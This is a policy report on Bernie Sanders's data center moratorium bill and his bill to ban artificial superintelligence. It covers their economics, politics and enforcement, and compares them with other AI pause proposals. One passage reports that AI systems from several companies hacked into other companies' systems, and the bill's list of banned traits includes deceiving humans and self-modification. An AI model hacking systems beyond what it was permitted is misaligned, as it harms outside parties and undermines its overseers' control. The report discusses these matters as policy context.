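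Sanders agreed that AI significantly affects the economy, but in the remarks Tangermann quotes, he neither predicted a recession nor denied that one would follow. The headline of Bolt (2026), *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*, therefore goes a little too far. Sanders's answer was still poor because, although investors may deserve to lose their money on a reckless bet, a recession would also put electricians and shop workers out of work.

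A moratorium would reduce US gross domestic product (GDP) by less than it reduced spending on data centers, because companies import much of the hardware and GDP measures only what the country itself produces. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on imported equipment, the project directly adds only $4 billion to GDP. AI investment has given the economy exceptional support, but its net contribution to growth is smaller than total spending suggests.

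AI's exact share of economic growth is hard to measure because official statistics mix it with other computing. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, tried several measures, the broadest of which counts all spending on information processing equipment, data centers and software. Trade in AI services makes little difference to the result because it is tiny next to the whole economy. In the second quarter of 2026, US exports of computer services, which include AI subscriptions sold abroad, ran at about $22 billion a year, and imports at $19 billion.

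A sudden halt would also do harm that this arithmetic doesn't include. Construction workers would lose their jobs at once, since the bill has no exemption for half-finished buildings, and a fall in technology shares would make many households poorer. A recession is a real possibility, though nobody can be confident that one would happen or that it would start immediately.

Sanders could have given a better reply, that a halt might bring forward a slump that was coming anyway and could make it smaller by stopping the spending sooner. That argument depends on a forecast by Gary Gensler, who used to lead the Securities and Exchange Commission. He told CNN that investment booms in new technologies eventually give way to cutbacks, and that the only question is how hard the recession will be.

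If the moratorium caused a recession, it could bring on some of the job losses that Sanders wants to prevent. The Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that firms have tended to make automation layoffs during recessions, and existing AI models would stay on sale during the halt. Letting companies finish the buildings they have started would reduce this risk, but the pause would take effect more slowly.

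### How support has changed

In December 2025, even senators friendly to environmental groups would not support a moratorium. Maria Cantwell of Washington said the groups should ask for more renewable energy instead. Ed Markey of Massachusetts praised their work but did not endorse a halt, and Wyden said he was not ready to endorse one (Davidson, 2025, *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium*). Eleven months later, Wyden tried to keep data centers off public lands. That fell well short of a national halt, but it shows how far some Democrats have moved.

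Food & Water Watch endorsed Sanders's bill the day he announced it. In the group's *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* (2026), its policy director, Mitch Jones, says it is still an open question "if – not how" the industry can ever operate safely. The bill sets conditions for construction to resume, but Jones leaves open the possibility that it never should.

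The American Association of University Professors joined the union National Nurses United in endorsing the bill. The association complains about universities that sign expensive contracts with AI companies, made-up answers from AI systems, and the theft of intellectual property. A halt on construction would not cancel those contracts or fix the models that universities already use.

Construction unions have more to lose from a moratorium than unions of professors and nurses, whose members do not build data centers. The AAUP calls the choice between union jobs and democratic oversight a false one, and the bill would require union jobs at data centers built after the halt. But that requirement would do little for workers whose current projects would stop on the first day. Many influential unions supported the new permitting law, according to Geman, and union groups praised it as a way to get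 the country building again.

States and towns have moved faster than Congress. Ocasio-Cortez said in March that more than 100 communities in 12 states had adopted moratoriums. New York now has a one-year halt, though two state senators had wanted three years. Fourteen other states have considered restrictions, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. But in March, Morgan Scarboro of MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, said that the state bills making real progress were generally modest and mostly helped governments gather information.

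Some Republican candidates also came to support a pause. Mike Rogers, the party's nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centers, and Stacy Garrity, its nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a "pause." Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor of Ohio, called for a "conditional moratorium." Rogers's moratorium would end after a year even if Congress did nothing, so it is a much smaller step than Sanders's.

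Democrats who might run for president in 2028 have been more careful. Before the midterms, Axios asked nearly 20 of them about a data center moratorium and about Sanders's separate call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. About half did not respond, and none embraced a halt to the technology itself. Only Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Ro Khanna of California had expressed support for a data center pause. Khanna wanted one in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. He has also introduced his own resolution on data centers, which *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) presents as a rival to Ocasio-Cortez's bill.

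### Local opposition and a national halt

Polls show strong opposition to local data centers. A Fox News poll cited by Axios found that 70% of voters opposed a local AI data center. Cohen cites a Gallup poll as showing that 71% of Americans oppose the construction of data centers, but Gallup asked about construction in people's own area. Someone could oppose a data center nearby because of the noise but accept one in another county.

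The closest figure to a national measure of support comes from an Associated Press story in Newsday, which reports that about 6 in 10 Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, support limiting the number of new data centers. This helps Sanders's case, but a limit could mean slower construction, while his bill would allow none. These polls also did not ask whether people would accept costlier AI services or a higher risk of recession in exchange. Support for a national halt is therefore probably below 60%, but it could still be substantial.

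The November elections are also hard to interpret. ABC News reported that anger over data centers and electricity prices helped elect Democrats who had promised to clamp down on the industry, and data centers also featured in ballot measures. But a voter could support those candidates because of electric bills without wanting to stop AI.

Congress's first major action after the election was to pass the permitting law. Schumer supported it, but most Democrats in both chambers voted against it. Blum reports that any version was less likely to pass once Democrats took control. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia voted no, citing local input on data centers as one reason, and said he believed the next Congress could negotiate a better bill.

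## How does it compare with other plans to pause AI?

Most plans to pause AI would limit the training of more capable models, while the Moratorium Act would limit construction of the data centers used to train and run them. In September 2026 Sanders announced a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the Ban Act), which deals with the models and is much closer to what the pause movement wants.

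Sanders had been working with people from that movement for months. On April 29, five weeks after he introduced the Moratorium Act, he hosted a panel at the Capitol with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, joined by video. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), all four thought that prominent warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not overstated. Tegmark put the risk of civilizational collapse from unregulated AI higher than that.

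Their agreement is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because the panel included no skeptics. Xue's presence was more informative. He called the idea of a US-China race an "inaccurate narrative" and said that international efforts to govern AI were fragmented. An adviser's opinion doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but it suggests that someone with ties to the government is open to talks.

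### The objection to his focus on extinction

Some critics of the AI industry think Sanders is focusing on the wrong threat. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, complain that he spent most of a panel on extinction and mentioned data centers and labor only in passing. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Bender says Sanders first calls runaway AI possible, then treats it as already happening. Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal of Northeastern University, adds that talk of AI escaping control blames a machine instead of the people who build it and profit from it.

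The complaint about blame fits Sanders's speeches better than his legislation. He talks about a runaway train, but both of his bills impose duties on companies, and the second includes prison sentences. Maréchal is also wrong that scientists overwhelmingly dismiss the danger. Hundreds of researchers signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, though researchers disagree widely about how likely extinction is.

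Bender's more specific doubt about treaties is that an AI treaty would require governments to control private companies, whereas nuclear agreements covered governments' own weapons. Controlling companies is harder, but the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires governments to police their chemical industries and let inspectors into private plants.

Hanna's worry about neglected harms is more convincing. The Moratorium Act's conditions cover jobs, electric bills and community consent as well as the future of humanity, but the Ban Act drops most of these.

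### How much would a construction halt slow AI?

A halt would work by limiting compute, the computing power available to train and run models. If the total stopped growing, a company that wanted to train a much bigger model would have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers.

But training methods also improve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Suppose a company has enough machines to perform 10^26 operations in a three-month training run, and the halt keeps it from adding more. If efficiency triples each year, a three-month run one year later would produce a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 operations at the start, and a run two years later would produce one that would have needed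 9 × 10^26.

The halt would still slow the company down. Suppose the company would otherwise have tripled its computing power each year, as well as its efficiency. Computing power multiplied by efficiency would then have grown 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. Under the halt, it would take two years to grow 9-fold and four years to grow 81-fold, so the company would keep advancing at half the speed.

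The example makes several assumptions:

- The company doesn't swap its chips for faster ones, which the bill might allow, and it doesn't move machines from serving customers to training.
- Efficiency keeps improving at the old rate. Researchers find better methods by running experiments on the same scarce machines, so progress could slow.
- The rate itself is right. Epoch AI's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which gives anything from about 3 to 28 times after two years.

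Each further improvement in a model usually takes a larger increase in compute, so a model trained with nine times the effective compute is not nine times as capable.

AI may now be speeding up the search for better methods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). METR measured how fast the models improved, not training efficiency. Still, if AI is doing more of the research, that work would continue under a halt that leaves every existing machine running.

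Developers in other countries could keep adding machines as well, although the bill's export ban would slow those who depend on American chips.

Half speed would matter a lot to anyone who thinks that safety research or regulation needs a few more years. A construction halt is also unusually easy to check, because a large data center needs a grid connection and is visible from the air, while a training run happens inside an existing building. The bill's political value to the pause movement may be greater than its direct effect, because Ocasio-Cortez might run for president in 2028 and could press other candidates to take a position.

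### Six proposals side by side

The Future of Life Institute published two of the best-known proposals. One is the 2023 letter that Sanders cites, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The other is a short October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Neither explains how a government would enforce what it proposes.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has written a far more detailed plan than Sanders's. Its draft international agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would cap the size of training runs. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes a treaty that would create an international agency to approve large training runs before they start.

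| Proposal | What it stops | What ends the pause | Who is bound | How compliance is checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 letter | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass | AI labs, voluntarily; governments step in if they refuse | The pause should be "verifiable"; no method given |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support | Not specified | Not specified |
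| MIRI draft agreement | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and research that leads toward superintelligence | AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Countries that join, and developers in them | Tracking chips, monitoring their use, inspections |
| PauseAI treaty | Training powerful general AI systems | Developers can guarantee safety | Countries that sign, and developers in them | An international agency approves training and release; governments track chips |
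| Moratorium Act | Building or upgrading AI data centers; many exports of AI hardware | Congress passes laws that meet the bill's conditions and expressly end the halt | Companies building in the US, and exporters | Energy Department reports, subpoenas and inspections |
| Ban Act | Superintelligence, permanently; advanced AI development, temporarily | For the temporary pause, a new department is staffed and has set rules | People and companies under US law | The new department monitors models and approves their release |

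MIRI's draft and the Moratorium Act both rely on control of hardware. The Moratorium Act would stop new sites but leave companies free to train whatever they like at existing ones. MIRI's draft would require inspections of existing sites and limit what their owners can train there. It would also restrict research on more efficient training methods, which would deal with the problem in the worked example but would mean policing what scientists study.

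The Ban Act's temporary pause would be easier to end than the other open-ended plans. It would end once a government department had enough staff and a set of rules, whether or not anyone had learned to control more capable AI. The president would also have a good deal of power over the timing. A president who disliked the pause could end it sooner by staffing the department quickly and writing weak rules, and one who liked it could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

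### What the Ban Act would do

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

The announcement followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to hold all three companies to their earlier promises to stop or pause development if their models outgrew their safeguards.

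Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first definition in the bill's text as beating human performance in most domains or tasks.

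The ban could cover models that companies already sell if it applies to AI that matches people, rather than only to AI that outperforms them. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. That term usually means AI about as capable as a person. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement uses a much higher threshold, applying to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

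The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic," and this clause may matter more than either definition. The six listed characteristics include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three others: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside a company.

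Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes a strong argument that this would outlaw today's leading models. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI," and both abilities are on the list. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. According to the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies could repair a model rather than delete it. But an ability such as deception may be hard to remove without making the model worse at many other things.

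The temporary pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Developers could keep working below that threshold, and better methods would help them as they would help the frozen company in the worked example. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a model trained just under the threshold would match one that needs nearly 9 × 10^25 operations now. The ban on precursor traits would still apply to that model because it covers systems of any size.

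After the pause, a company would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty," which presumably means the government could dissolve them. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A researcher who ignored clear signs that a model had a banned trait could therefore be guilty even without intending the model to have it. That would make people careful, but because the traits are so loosely defined, it could also scare them away from useful research, including safety research.

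### Support for the Ban Act and objections to it

Some current employees at AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who also supports the bill and was speaking only for himself, thinks the current path will most likely lead to existential catastrophe. These warnings, like the executives', are more credible because they go against the speakers' own interests, but they don't show that most of their colleagues agree.

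Some groups that share the sponsors' worry withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants a verifiable deal between the United States and China, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach."

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes the bill outright. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that AI already has tangible benefits while many of the worst risks are speculative, so safety work should continue alongside development. He adds that China would not stop developing AI, so the risks would remain and the United States would fall behind.

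Castro is right that a pause would delay real benefits, including medical ones. His claim that the risks are speculative is weaker after the summer's hacking incidents, which showed that companies did not fully control their existing models. Those incidents did not show that a future model could destroy humanity, and Sanders still relies on expert opinion for that claim.

Roll Call reports that others, including people in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that letting companies follow voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." This is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address the concern about other countries. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, but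 the domestic pause would start first, as in the Moratorium Act. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and he would have to negotiate any agreement made before 2029.

### What each of Sanders's bills leaves out

The Ban Act would close the largest gap in the Moratorium Act by stopping companies from training more advanced models in their existing data centers. It also covers the release of models and, unlike the Moratorium Act, includes penalties.

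A company could obey the Ban Act and still build data centers as fast as it liked. The official summary contains nothing about electric bills, water, subsidies, union jobs or the consent of nearby towns. It also has no plan for workers who lose their jobs to AI that falls short of superintelligence. The summary describes export controls as a policy for the government to pursue, while the Moratorium Act would immediately ban many hardware exports.

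If Congress passed both bills, the Ban Act would not end the construction halt. Its reviews of advanced AI might meet part of the Moratorium Act's first condition, but not the conditions on jobs and data centers. The two bills would reinforce each other, since it is harder to train an AI secretly when nobody can build a new data center for it.

The Moratorium Act has stronger local political support. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data center development in the November elections. Support for the Ban Act's approach is harder to measure. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Sanders told the April panel that 95% oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. However, a person could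 hold both opinions and still prefer safety rules to a ban.

Sanders now seems to be putting more of his effort into the Ban Act. Giella describes a Senate speech after the elections in which Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked for a law that pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in Britain have sought a similar ban.

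The Ban Act, S. 5493 in the Senate, faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse on January 3, 2027, along with the Moratorium Act. In a podcast interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a narrower successor, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. The Ban Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, so the new bill would need its own definition. Its drafters would have to decide how much of the research an AI can do before the company using it breaks the law.
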